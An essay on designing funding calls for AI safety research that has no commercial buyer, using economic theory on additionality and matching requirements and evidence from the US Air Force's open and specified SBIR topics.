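# Designing funding calls for AI safety research that has no commercial market

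## What a funding call is and what it means for research to have no market

A funding call is a public invitation to apply for research money, with stated rules on which topics and costs it covers, who can apply and how proposals will be chosen. Governments and charitable foundations use calls to fund research in many fields, and AI safety is one of the newer ones. AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. AI companies pay for some of this research themselves, since a product that customers or governments consider dangerous is hard to sell. Funding calls can add the most by supporting safety research that would help many people but earn none of them money.

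The designer of a funding call has to decide how open the topic is, whether to involve money from other sources, and who may apply. An open call lets applicants choose the problem or the approach within a broad aim, while a specified call describes in detail the problem or product the funder wants. A matching requirement means the applicant must cover a stated share of the cost from other sources. A matching offer is an optional top-up that the funder pays when others also contribute. Eligibility rules restrict applicants by criteria such as country, type of organisation, size or age.

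### One proposal's path through a call

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on the risks of advanced AI, opened a fund called the Alignment Project for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The institute's *How to apply* sets out the timetable. Researchers had from the announcement on 30 July until 10 September to submit an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, which is a short outline of the idea. The institute checked that applicants qualified, then judged the outlines for quality, and planned to reply within a week. Shortlisted researchers got four weeks to write a full application and budget, with help from an adviser the institute assigned. A panel that did not include the adviser then assessed the application, and decisions were due in November. Winners signed a standard agreement and started work within two weeks.

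The institute paid monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones, so researchers had to cover their costs first. This makes little difference to a university, but someone working alone has to find a month's living costs. The institute considers paying in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

A funder needs some way to turn the panel's judgements into a list of winners. The US Air Force does this fairly mechanically in its part of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the US federal programme of research awards to small firms. Several government evaluators independently score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential, according to *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024). The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the proposals with the highest totals until the budget runs out, which sets the cutoff. A contracting officer then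 issues the contracts and occasionally drops a winner for a reason such as an ineligible cost.

Research with no buyer does badly under a scheme like that, because one of the three scores measures commercial prospects. The Alignment Project's criteria are less strict, but in one of them it asks applicants to consider how their research fits the needs of industry or regulators.

The three rules act at different points along this path, and each acts more than once. Topic openness matters when researchers read the announcement and decide whether any work they want to do would fit, and again when reviewers judge how well a proposal serves the call's aim. Eligibility is formally checked after submission, but the rule probably has most of its effect earlier, when people see that they fail it and don't write a proposal. A matching requirement applies to the budget, where the applicant has to show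 who will pay the rest, but a researcher with no likely partner will have given up well before that. It may also affect the scoring, if reviewers take a company's contribution as a sign of quality. A matching offer lets researchers without partners compete, but they end up with less money than those who have them.

A rule can change who applies and who is chosen, and nobody can tell from a list of winners which has happened. Suppose a call receives ten proposals for theoretical work and funds one of them. The funder could double that number by persuading twenty theorists to apply instead of ten, or by changing the scoring so that one in five succeeds. But if an eligibility rule keeps all ten out, no change to the scoring will help. If reviewers turn down every theory proposal, advertising the call more widely will only lead more people to waste time applying.

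In the Air Force data, among firms that had never won an SBIR award, 9.7% of applicants to the open calls already had venture capital (money from investors who buy into young firms), compared with 2.3% of applicants to the specified calls. Comparing the two sets of winners without accounting for this would therefore credit openness with success that came from differences between the firms. Howell and colleagues conclude that openness also has its own effect, partly because it draws more inventive work from broadly the same firms. The type of call can thus also affect what a given applicant chooses to propose. This may matter a good deal for safety research, since the same theorist could offer a sellable tool to one call and an unsellable theorem to another.

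### Work that nobody buys

A company that considers a research project has to ask what the project is worth to it. Private value is what a project is worth in money to the applicant or its backers. Social value is what the project is worth to everyone, including people who pay nothing for it. The difference comes mostly from spillovers, the benefits of research that reach people or firms who did not pay for it. If V stands for private value, S for social value and C for the cost, a company will pay when V is greater than C. A call has something to add when

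S > C > V,

that is, when the work is worth doing but nobody stands to profit from doing it. Economists have rested the case for public research money on this gap since Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow wrote about it in 1959 and 1962.

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, describe a firm that ranks its possible projects by expected return and funds them in order until the next project would earn less than the cost of the money. The projects below that line go unfunded, but they can miss it by very different amounts. A project that misses by a few per cent might need only a small subsidy, while one that would earn nothing needs somebody else to pay for all of it. Research with "no commercial market" falls towards the bottom of this list, though this is a matter of degree and a project's place can change.

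Three imaginary projects will serve as examples throughout.

The first is a defence against misuse, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from helping a novice build a biological weapon. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in building such weapons. A company in that position needs the filter to sell its model. The filter's social value is enormous, but so is its private value, so the company has good reason to pay for it.

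The next example is an audit tool, software that lets an outsider check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. Its possible buyers are AI developers, auditing firms and regulators, and how much they would pay depends largely on the law. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. If outside audits became compulsory, the same tool could go from the bottom of a buyer's priorities to the top.

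The last project is theoretical work on risks among many interacting AI systems. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and agents from different companies increasingly deal with one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines these "multi-agent" risks to include conflict and collusion between agents, as well as failures that cascade from one system to the next. A theorist might try to work out when trading agents start to collude without being told to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) stresses that these risks inherently involve many actors. Nobody buys a result like the theorist's because no single company is responsible for the failure, so none can charge for preventing it, and everyone can use the theorem for free once it is published.

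The theory project can still have value to the person who does it. A good paper can lead to a job or a promotion, and some people would work on the problem out of curiosity. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), a call from a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, has a track for early-career researchers in which the foundation considers how much a grant would help the applicant's career. A researcher whom a university pays to do other work may therefore pursue a project that has no buyer even without a grant, but slowly and in the evenings.

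Companies may still fund research that has no buyer. In June 2026 Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and other funders announced a call of up to $10 million for research on multi-agent AI safety. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone". The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the project's supporters. A company might fund such work to improve its reputation, or because its own agents will have to operate in the same environment as everyone else's. But the second motive is weak on its own, because each company benefits whether or not it contributes and so would rather the others paid.

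The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) draws the line between market and non-market work in much the same place. It predicts that market forces will deal with some multi-agent problems and that others will "fall through the gaps". The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes commercial product development, but also purely conceptual work and simple game-theoretic models with no credible route to realistic AI agents. The funders may well have good scientific reasons for those last two exclusions, but some versions of the theory project have no buyer and could not get money from this call either.

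### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Additionality is the extent to which a grant causes work that would not otherwise have happened. Crowding out occurs when public or charitable money replaces private spending. In *Performance Evaluation of Policies and Programmes*, Jaffe (2013) compares a programme to a new drug, where a patient's recovery is not enough to show that the drug worked because the patient might have recovered without it. If a funder pays for the misuse filter, the filter will get built and the final report will look good, but the company would have built it anyway, so the grant only saves the company money.

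Additionality is a matter of degree. David and colleagues work through three cases for a firm that receives a grant. A firm that cannot raise any more money does extra research worth the whole grant. A firm that can raise money, but at a rising cost, does extra research worth less than the grant, because part of the grant replaces its own spending. In the third case, the grant reassures investors, so the firm can raise money more cheaply and spends more of its own on research than before. If few people can do the research, some of the benefit may also be lost because part of the new money goes into higher pay for the same people. This could well apply to AI safety, where theorists with the right training are presumably scarce.

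David and colleagues describe pressure inside public agencies for a high success rate. An official who wants successes will favour proposals that look sure to succeed, and the features that make a project look safe tend to be the ones that would have attracted private money. On this account, even careful selection can push a programme towards the projects that least need its funding.

Some funders try to judge additionality in advance. The Cooperative AI Foundation tells applicants that it wants to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, though it acknowledges that this is often hard to assess. It treats commercial value as a warning sign, since research that could yield lucrative patents can usually find money elsewhere. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, a call on the security of interacting AI systems, allows for-profit companies to apply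 but tells them to be ready to explain why they need a grant. These are reasonable things to ask, but applicants know the answers much better than funders do and have an obvious interest in saying that they need the grant.

Measuring additionality after the grants are made requires estimating what the winners would have done without the money, and the best guide is what similar applicants did after being rejected. Researchers who never applied are a poor comparison because they may have had no such project in mind. Rejected applicants as a whole are also an imperfect comparison because funders pick the proposals they expect to succeed. Jaffe (2002), in *Building Programme Evaluation into the Design of Public Research-Support Programmes*, calls this the selectivity problem and offers two ways to reduce it. The funder can award some of the grants by lottery, or it can record how it ranked the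 applicants and give the rankings to evaluators. Evaluators can then use regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who just made the cutoff with those who just missed it. Applicants who just missed the cutoff also help evaluators detect crowding out, because if they go on to pay for the same work themselves, the winners would probably have done so too.

Such records are rarer than they should be. The Air Force never publishes the names of losing applicants or anyone's scores. Howell and colleagues could get them only from its internal files, which were missing several years of evaluation data because of an accidental deletion in 2016. An evaluator also needs a suitable measure of success. Howell and colleagues used later military contracts, venture capital and patents. The theory project would score zero on all three whether it won or lost, so an evaluator would instead have to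 find out whether the losing theorists did the research anyway, and how much later.

Even a complete record of losing applicants omits the people whom the rules discouraged from applying. Learning about them requires comparing calls with different rules, or the same call before and after a rule change. This matters because the rest of the evidence has to show whether a call's rules can steer money to work like the theory project. For that to happen, theorists must be allowed to apply and able to afford it, reviewers must choose them over people with something to sell, and the grant must pay for research they would not otherwise have done.

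## Economic theory of what firms pay for and whom matching admits

Nelson and Arrow argue for public research money on the grounds that firms struggle to profit from what they discover. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't tell what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. A buyer who does pay can copy it at almost no cost and compete with the seller.

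Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. The discoverer might be able to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. But another inventor who hears the news and starts testing related metals has also used the finding, and no patent office could work out what that inventor owes. Research is also risky, and firms can't insure themselves against failure because the insurance would weaken their reason to succeed. A finding costs the same to produce however many people use it, so it does the most good at a price of zero, but then the discoverer earns nothing.

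Arrow concludes that firms will underinvest most in basic research, because its results are used mainly in other research. The theory project, on when trading agents start to collude, is a good example, since most readers of the theorem would be other researchers. He thinks governments or other bodies that don't have to make a profit need to pay for such work. Garber and Romer, in *Evaluating the federal role in financing health-related research*, name stronger property rights as the alternative to direct subsidies. Stronger property rights would be a poor choice for the theorem, which prevents little harm unless every company with trading agents is free to use it.

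The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) points out that firms also benefit from their rivals' applied research without paying for it. The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, recommends judging public research spending by its net value to the public rather than by how basic the work is. A funder applying that test could support an audit tool and reject a theorem.

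The biomedical researcher Terence Kealey is among those who reject the case for public funding altogether. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review of his work in *Issues in Science and Technology*, replies that drug companies pay for nearly all modern drug development but rely heavily on knowledge from publicly funded research. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support, but finds that the evidence still favours the presumption that markets alone provide too little research. Nelson himself came to find the market-failure argument incomplete. His *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) objects that showing that firms do something badly doesn't explain who would do it well. Part of his answer is that universities and public laboratories have much stronger habits of publishing what they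 find.

### Safety spending by AI companies and their clients

Arrow's argument is not specific to AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing firms. These clients might be travel agencies that use it to run a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

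The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates an access fee with each client. The clients decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. Each client's cost per unit sold is

a + b / (x + y^ρ)^β,

where y is the amount of safety-training data the provider uses and x is the amount the client adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data fits a client's task less well than the client's own. The term b scales the cost of accidents that more data would prevent, β sets how quickly those accidents become rarer, and a covers all other costs.

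An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from this, but the industry gains much less. If there are five clients whose products score 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a client gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own costs as the whole industry does. Clients therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

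This may still not be too much for society. If one also counts what consumers gain from the products, clients with that degree of similarity overinvest only when there are at least eight of them. Even that calculation leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

The provider's safety training helps every client at once, but the provider earns money from it only through access fees, and each client keeps part of the benefit when they negotiate. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, clients pay by subscription, ρ is 0.5, and clients do some safety training of their own regardless, the provider uses about a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit. Clients would together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately, so they don't make that deal. Under other assumptions, competition between clients pushes the provider's investment back up, so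 Tsoy concludes only that the provider may invest too little.

Tsoy suggests that subsidizing the provider could help. Moving existing legal liability from the clients to the provider would not help, because the provider would charge higher fees. A fairly small subsidy might be enough, since the provider already has reason to do some of this work.

Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors, the kind that become steadily rarer with more training data, and leaves out catastrophes. This restriction is important because the companies in the model invest in safety to avoid losing money in accidents, and a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster ten times as costly as one that would bankrupt it therefore gives it little more reason to be careful. The model also gives little reason to expect anyone to pay for the theory project, since no single company would bear the cost of collusion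 between agents.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) comes closer to that sort of research. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, and the paper recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, but its argument about research can be judged separately. Safety research consists largely of ideas and algorithms, which spread easily to competitors. Most of its cost is also fixed and upfront. If four companies split a market that one used to hold, each must recover the same research cost from roughly a quarter of the sales.

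Trout expects this to hold back some kinds of safety research more than others. Companies have put a lot of work into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique central to their products that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Trout expects the shortage in exploratory work, where progress needs new scientific ideas, and calls public grants "essential" for addressing it. A shared insurer might pay for some of this research, much as American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But Trout doubts that insurers would fund speculative techniques with no bearing on the products they insure.

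The argument is plausible, but Trout has little data to support it. The closest evidence in the paper is about pollution control. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in it, which fits the theory, but a later study contradicted that result.

### Which projects a matching requirement lets through

A matching requirement treats projects that nearly pay for themselves very differently from those that earn almost nothing. Suppose a project costs c, has a private value v, and the applicant must pay a share m of the cost. Without a grant, the applicant goes ahead if v ≥ c. With a grant they pay only mc, so they gain from winning only if v ≥ mc. Leaving aside the cost of applying, the grant is additional only when

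mc ≤ v < c.

Suppose each of the three imaginary projects costs £400,000 and the match is 50%, so a winner must find the other £200,000. The private values below are invented.

| Project | Private value | Without a grant | With a grant | Effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | £500,000 | Company gains £100,000 and goes ahead | Company gains £300,000 | Saves the company £200,000 |
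| Audit tool | £250,000 | Developer would lose £150,000 and drops it | Developer gains £50,000 | Causes the project |
| Theory project | £20,000 | Theorist would lose £380,000 and drops it | Theorist would still lose £180,000 and doesn't apply | None |

The theorist would apply only if the match was 5% or less, since 5% of £400,000 is £20,000. A matching requirement therefore removes projects with low private value but not those with high private value.

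A stricter match makes this worse. At 80%, the applicant has to find £320,000. The audit tool's developer drops out, but the filter company still applies because it was willing to pay the whole £400,000. No value of m below 100% will deter it, so the funder can only turn it away by other means, such as asking whether the work has a buyer.

Matching makes the funder's money go further. A budget of £2 million could half-fund ten of these projects or pay for five in full. If all five fully funded projects were additional, the matched call would do equally well if half of its ten were. But its additional projects would include work like audit tools and never theorems. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the social value of each, which applicants don't consider in their decision.

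Innovate UK, the British government's main agency for business research grants, provides some realistic values of m. *Are “Complementary Policies” Substitutes?* (Pless, 2019) reports that it paid 70% of a small firm's costs for feasibility studies and industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. The rates for medium-sized firms were ten percentage points lower. On a £400,000 development project, a small firm would therefore have to pay £220,000 and a medium-sized one £260,000. The audit tool, which has a private value of £250,000, would be worth building for the small firm but not for the medium-sized one. The theory project would not be worth doing for either firm at any of these rates, though it would probably count as fundamental research, which Innovate UK treats separately.

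Applying for a grant also costs time and money. If an application costs k and succeeds with probability p, an applicant who would not go ahead alone will apply only if p(v − mc) ≥ k, which is the same as

v ≥ mc + k/p.

Suppose an application costs £5,000 and one in ten succeeds. The minimum private value at a 50% match rises from £200,000 to £250,000, so the audit tool's developer only just breaks even by applying. The filter company saves £200,000 if it wins, so its one-in-ten chance is worth £20,000, four times the cost of applying, and it applies. If reviewers also give credit for commercial prospects, as those in the US Air Force programme do, the company's chances are better than one in ten and its advantage grows.

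So abolishing the match may not be enough to bring the theorist back. A fully funded grant is worth £20,000 to the theorist, and a one-in-ten chance of it is worth £2,000, less than the £5,000 cost of applying. The theorist would need at least a one-in-four chance or a much lower application cost. A short first-stage outline, like the one the UK AI Security Institute asks for, could reduce that cost. The calculation assumes that the salary in the grant only just compensates the theorist for their time. Someone without another job would probably value the salary more.

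### Applicants without cash, and donors who pay the match

The model so far assumes that anyone who values a project at more than it costs can pay for it. This is often false for non-profits, and when it is, a matching requirement measures an applicant's wealth more than its commitment. A charity that works on AI safety might value the theorem at well over its £400,000 cost because of the harm it could prevent, but have only £30,000 in the bank. It can't fund the work alone or meet a 50% match. With a 5% match, it could pay its £20,000 share, and the work would happen only because of the grant, even though the charity values the project at more than its full cost.

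Small firms can also be short of cash, particularly if their research needs an expensive machine that they can't buy in stages. According to Pless, such shortages partly explain why small British firms respond differently to subsidies than larger ones do. A large, rich company that asks for a grant is therefore more likely to be in the filter company's position than a small one with an equally valuable idea.

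A donor can also pay the match. If a foundation gives the theorist £200,000, the theorist can apply to a 50% call despite having no commercial prospects. Access then depends on knowing a willing donor, which seems likely to favour established researchers in well-connected places. If the foundation would otherwise have given the £200,000 to another safety project, the match has only moved money within the field. A university might instead count the time of staff it already employs, in which case the match consists partly of salaries it was already paying.

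Companies could also share the match. If ten of them each value the theorem at £25,000, none would pay £200,000 alone, but together they value it at £250,000, so they could all gain by splitting the bill. A call that offers money only if they contribute might give them a reason to organise, which the clients in Tsoy's model fail to do. Even with that offer, each company would prefer that the other nine paid.

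There are good reasons to want applicants to risk their own money. Arrow discusses coinsurance, where an insurer covers only part of a loss so that the customer still has a reason to be careful. A matching requirement gives research applicants a similar reason. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch describes how the US Army Air Corps bought combat aircraft before the Second World War. It announced in general terms what it wanted, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner got a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, development had become so expensive that companies competed with drawings instead, and the government usually paid even for those. Hitch complains that companies made optimistic promises and that the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic.

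Matching could discourage that sort of exaggeration in safety research too. But the aircraft companies paid for their prototypes because the Air Corps was going to buy the winning plane, and a theorist has no such contract to win. If the theorist refuses to put in £200,000, the funder learns that the theorem won't be profitable for the theorist, which it presumably already knew. Matching is more useful where private and social value tend to rise together, because an applicant's willingness to pay is then evidence of whether the work is worth doing.

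### Should the funder choose the topic?

The best argument for an open call is that applicants know of ideas the funder doesn't. Arrow notes that early in a line of research nobody has much basis for preferring one approach to another, so it makes sense to start with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as results come in. Nelson thinks that in many cases the people involved had not even imagined the path that research eventually took, let alone estimated its chances. A funder can't write a detailed specification for an idea nobody has had. Officials may also choose topics badly. Arrow cites Hitch's view that governments avoid risky inventions and centralise too much.

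But applicants choose projects with their own interests in mind. Suppose a researcher could propose either the audit tool, with a private value of £250,000, or the theorem, with a private value of £20,000. An open call would pay the full cost of whichever project won. The researcher would prefer to propose the theorem only if it were more than 12.5 times as likely to win, even if the theorem would do much more good. With a 50% match, the researcher would never propose the theorem. An open call might therefore attract people who could do neglected work but encourage them to propose something else. They might also propose work they already planned to do and add an introduction that mentions the call's theme.

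Much of this disagreement disappears if the funder specifies the problem but not the solution. A call for research on collusion between AI agents excludes the misuse filter, which no matching requirement can do, and still lets theorists choose their methods. The funder does have to know which problems lack buyers. That seems much easier than knowing which solutions will work, although the funder will miss problems that nobody has thought of yet.

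### Predictions that data could contradict

If this account of matching is right, raising a call's required match should reduce proposals from universities and non-profits more than proposals from companies with products to sell. The remaining applicants should also need the money less. One could test this by following applicants who just miss the funding cutoff. More of them should carry out their projects without the grant when the required match is high than when it is low. If fewer do, something other than private value, perhaps a shortage of cash, matters more.

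Non-profits may stay away from a matching call because they lack cash or because their work has little private value, and a funder can tell which by changing what counts as a match. If they lack only cash, letting them count donors' gifts or staff time should bring many of them back at the same m. If few return, the requirement was probably keeping out work that no outside backer wanted to pay for either.

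If a call drops its matching requirement but keeps a long application and a low success rate, the number of theoretical proposals should rise only slightly. Shortening the application should then bring in more. If dropping the match alone brings in many theorists, the invented £20,000 is far too low, and researchers gain much more from a grant than this model assumes.

Comparing what the same researchers propose to different calls would test the effect of openness. Researchers who could do either sellable or unsellable work should propose more sellable projects to a fully open call than to one that names a problem without buyers. If they propose just as much unsellable work to the open call, the worry that applicants will choose projects to suit themselves is overdone, and the funder loses little by letting them choose.

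Tsoy's and Trout's arguments together imply that companies will tend to focus their own safety research on errors in their products, and do less exploratory work and less research on failures that involve many companies. A large body of company research on multi-agent risks would count against this, unless grants or other outside money had paid for it.

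## Open and specified calls compared in the US Air Force

The best evidence on how open a call should be comes from the US Air Force, which ran open and specified calls side by side. Its specified SBIR topics were very narrow. One was for a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added an open topic, where a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. From then on, each round of applications had one open topic and many specified ones (61 in the second round of 2019).

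Howell and colleagues compared what happened to the winners and losers of both kinds of call, and published the final version of their study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. They had unusually good access, partly because one of them worked for the Air Force and another served as an unpaid government employee to do the research.

Both kinds of topic went through the same review process, sometimes with the same reviewers. For the first stage, which tested an idea, an open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, and a specified award paid $150,000 for nine months. Open winners only had to produce a report on whether their technology could work for the Air Force. First-stage winners could then apply for $300,000 to $2 million to build a prototype, and in later rounds the Air Force also offered matching funds at this second stage.

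Applicants to open topics also had better odds. An average open topic had about 275 applicants, of whom roughly half won, while a specified topic had about 14, of whom two or three won. A firm that would not write a proposal for a one-in-six chance might write one for an even chance, so some of the open topics' appeal may have come from the odds rather than from openness.

### How regression discontinuity works here

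The Air Force's scores and budget cutoff allowed Howell and colleagues to use regression discontinuity. Suppose 14 firms apply to a topic and there is money for two. The firms ranked second and third may be a point apart, and a slightly larger budget would have funded both. If firms that just win later do much better than firms that just lose, the award is the most likely reason.

This works only if nobody can push a favoured applicant over the cutoff. A single evaluator would find that hard, because two others score the same proposal separately and the budget sets the cutoff. The sub-scores for technology, team and commercial potential also often rank applicants differently. For 81% of applicants, at least one sub-score didn't match the outcome, meaning that a loser scored above the lowest winner on it or a winner scored below the highest loser. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious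 cluster of firms just above the cutoff. They also found no jump at the cutoff in any of 11 characteristics that firms had before the decision, such as age, size and earlier patents.

Few firms sit exactly at the cutoff, so the main analysis uses all of them but gives more weight to those nearby. In simplified form, the model is

Y = α + β₁ × Award + β₂ × Award × Open + controls + error.

Y is 1 if the firm later achieved a given outcome, such as a patent, and 0 otherwise. Award is 1 for winners, and Open is 1 for firms in an open topic. The controls include the firm's score, its rank on either side of the cutoff and the topic it applied to. The effect of winning a specified award is β₁, and the effect of winning an open one is β₁ + β₂.

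### What winning changed

The main sample has 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had never won an SBIR award. Of these, 1,056 applied to open topics and 1,227 to specified ones. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023, at least three years after the last award. The table gives the effects in percentage points, and its last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

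| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a specified award | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | −8.6 | 20.0 (1 to 39) |
| Venture capital | +11.8 | −0.6 | 12.4 (1 to 24) |
| Any patent | +8.9 | −8.7 | 17.6 (4 to 31) |
| High-originality patent | +7.0 | −1.4 | 8.4 (3 to 14) |
| Two or more further SBIR awards | −0.7 | +9.3 | −10.0 (−20 to 0) |

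Open awards helped firms on all four outcomes the Air Force wanted, whereas specified awards helped with none of them and only made firms somewhat more likely to win further SBIR awards. The difference per dollar is even greater because open awards were a third the size of specified ones.

The estimates are very imprecise. For military contracts, the difference between the two kinds of award could be anywhere from 1 to 39 points. The effect of an open award alone has a p-value of 0.019, which implies a range of about 2 to 21 points, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about the size of this effect. All the results for open awards also come from only six competitions.

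The estimates are steadier in the larger sample of all 21,365 proposals since 2003, which includes those from repeat applicants. In that sample, an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 7.4 percentage points, venture capital by 11.2, a patent by 9.5 and a high-originality patent by 6.6. The effects of specified awards on these outcomes all lie within 2.5 points of zero, so bad luck in a small sample is unlikely to explain their poor results. Losing the best projects to open topics doesn't explain them either, because specified awards had no positive effect on these outcomes in 2003–16, before open topics existed. The large negative figures for specified awards in the table, which account for about half the difference in patents, are less reliable because they mostly disappear in the larger sample.

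An earlier version of the study, summarised for the Cato Institute, estimated the effects of open calls at 7.5 points for military contracts and 5.4 for venture capital. That version had a shorter follow-up and included firms that had already won SBIR awards. The effects were in the same direction, but the venture capital estimate has since doubled, so it would be unwise to rely on any exact figure.

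### Whether different applicants explain the gap

Open topics attracted younger firms with more venture capital. This difference alone can't create an apparent effect of winning, because the study compares winners with losers of the same competition. But it could explain why open awards had larger effects, if those firms were better able to use an award. In that case, the Air Force could have achieved the same benefit by keeping its specified topics and inviting different firms. Howell and colleagues test this explanation in three ways.

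The difference between open and specified awards changes little after controlling for each firm's age, its number of employees, and which of 25 narrow technology fields its proposal belonged to. It falls from 20.0 points to 18.6 for military contracts, and from 12.4 to 10.9 for venture capital. When the firms are split at the median age of four years, the difference in military contracts is 29 points among older firms, so young startups can't account for all of it. The difference in venture capital is 22 points among young firms and practically zero among older ones.

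Howell and colleagues then looked only at the specified programme, where some topics were looser than others. They used a computer model to turn each proposal's summary into a list of numbers, with similar proposals getting similar lists. They counted a topic as less specific if its proposals varied a lot in how close they were to the topic's average. The effect of winning an award on a firm's chance of a patent was 7.4 percentage points larger in the least specific third of topics than in the rest, or 5.8 points larger with controls. The advantage for military contracts was weaker and disappeared with controls, and there was no clear advantage for venture capital.

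This test measures how varied the proposals were, which is only a rough guide to how much freedom the Air Force gave applicants. One of the topics that scored as least specific called for a wearable device to characterise chemical hazards. It left firms a good deal of choice about how to solve the problem, though most people would call it fairly specific.

The most convincing test uses 507 firms that had applied to specified topics before 2018 and later applied to an open one. With controls, winning the open award raised their chance of a later military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a high-originality patent by 10.7 points. The estimated increase in their chance of raising venture capital was 5.6 points, which could be due to chance. For firms that applied to both programmes, winning a specified award had an effect close to zero. These firms may be unusually adaptable, but they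 were not newcomers whom only an open topic could attract.

Unmeasured differences between applicants, such as the quality of their managers, could also affect the results. Howell and colleagues estimate the size of this effect by assuming that unmeasured differences bias the results in the same direction as measured ones. Under the most conservative assumptions in the literature, correcting for this bias would cut the gaps between open and specified awards in military contracts and venture capital by about half. Unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as measured ones to eliminate these gaps. For patents, the same correction increases the advantage of open awards.

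So openness itself probably affects patents and military contracts. The case for an effect on venture capital is much weaker, because venture capital seems to depend on having young, fast-growing firms among the applicants.

### Repeat winners and the law since 2022

SBIR has long had firms that live on its awards and rarely sell anything, which critics call "SBIR mills". The specified programme seems to help create them. In the main sample, winning one specified award raised a firm's chance of winning at least two more by 9.3 percentage points, an effect Howell and colleagues call lock-in. That estimate is barely statistically significant, but in the 2003–16 data the effect on further awards is 5.7 points and much more certain.

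Open awards show no such effect, though the open programme began in 2018 and had little time to develop regulars. Howell and colleagues therefore checked who applied in its third year, 2020. Nearly all the open applicants had won nothing from the Air Force programme in the previous three years, compared with about 60% of applicants to specified topics in 2019. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a 2022 review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that 43% of the Air Force's open winners were new and that open awards arrived 108 to 126 days faster on average.

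In 2022 Congress required every Defense Department component that participates in SBIR to issue at least one open topic a year, starting in fiscal year 2023. All 12 participating components released topics they described as open that year, but GAO found that some looked much like their specified topics.

SBIR's legal authority then lapsed at the end of September 2025. The *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act*, signed on 13 April 2026, restored it until 30 September 2031, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The act does not mention open topics, so the 2022 requirement appears to stand. Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which incorporates the act, still requires reports on how many firms apply to open and specified topics and how many win.

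Congress has done less about repeat winners. From fiscal year 2027 each agency must limit how many proposals a firm can submit, but can choose whether to set the limit per year, per round or per topic. In the Congressional Record, a senator reports assurances from the Pentagon that it will set the limit per topic. A per-topic limit would hardly affect a firm that depends on applying to dozens of topics. Congress also tightened the performance standards for frequent winners in 2022, but the Niskanen Center points out that firms failing them can still win up to 20 early-stage awards from each agency the next year.

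### What carries over to research without a buyer

The Air Force's open topic did not specify a technology, but it invited "dual-purpose" technologies, which have both military and civilian uses, and was meant for firms already developing something to sell. Commercial potential was also one of the three sub-scores. Suppose each is out of ten. An outstanding theory proposal that gets 9 for technology, 9 for its team and 1 for commercial potential totals 19, and loses to a decent misuse filter that gets 7 for each, or 21. The theorist could have applied under the open topic's subject rules, but would have needed a small firm and had very little chance of winning.

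Howell and colleagues think the open awards worked largely by introducing firms to a customer. A firm that already had a product for civilian buyers could show that the military might want it too, then take that evidence to investors. They describe dual use as "central to this mechanism". Aevum, which designs rockets that launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. The $50,000 can't have paid for developing the rocket in those two months, so if the award helped, it presumably did so by getting the Air Force's attention.

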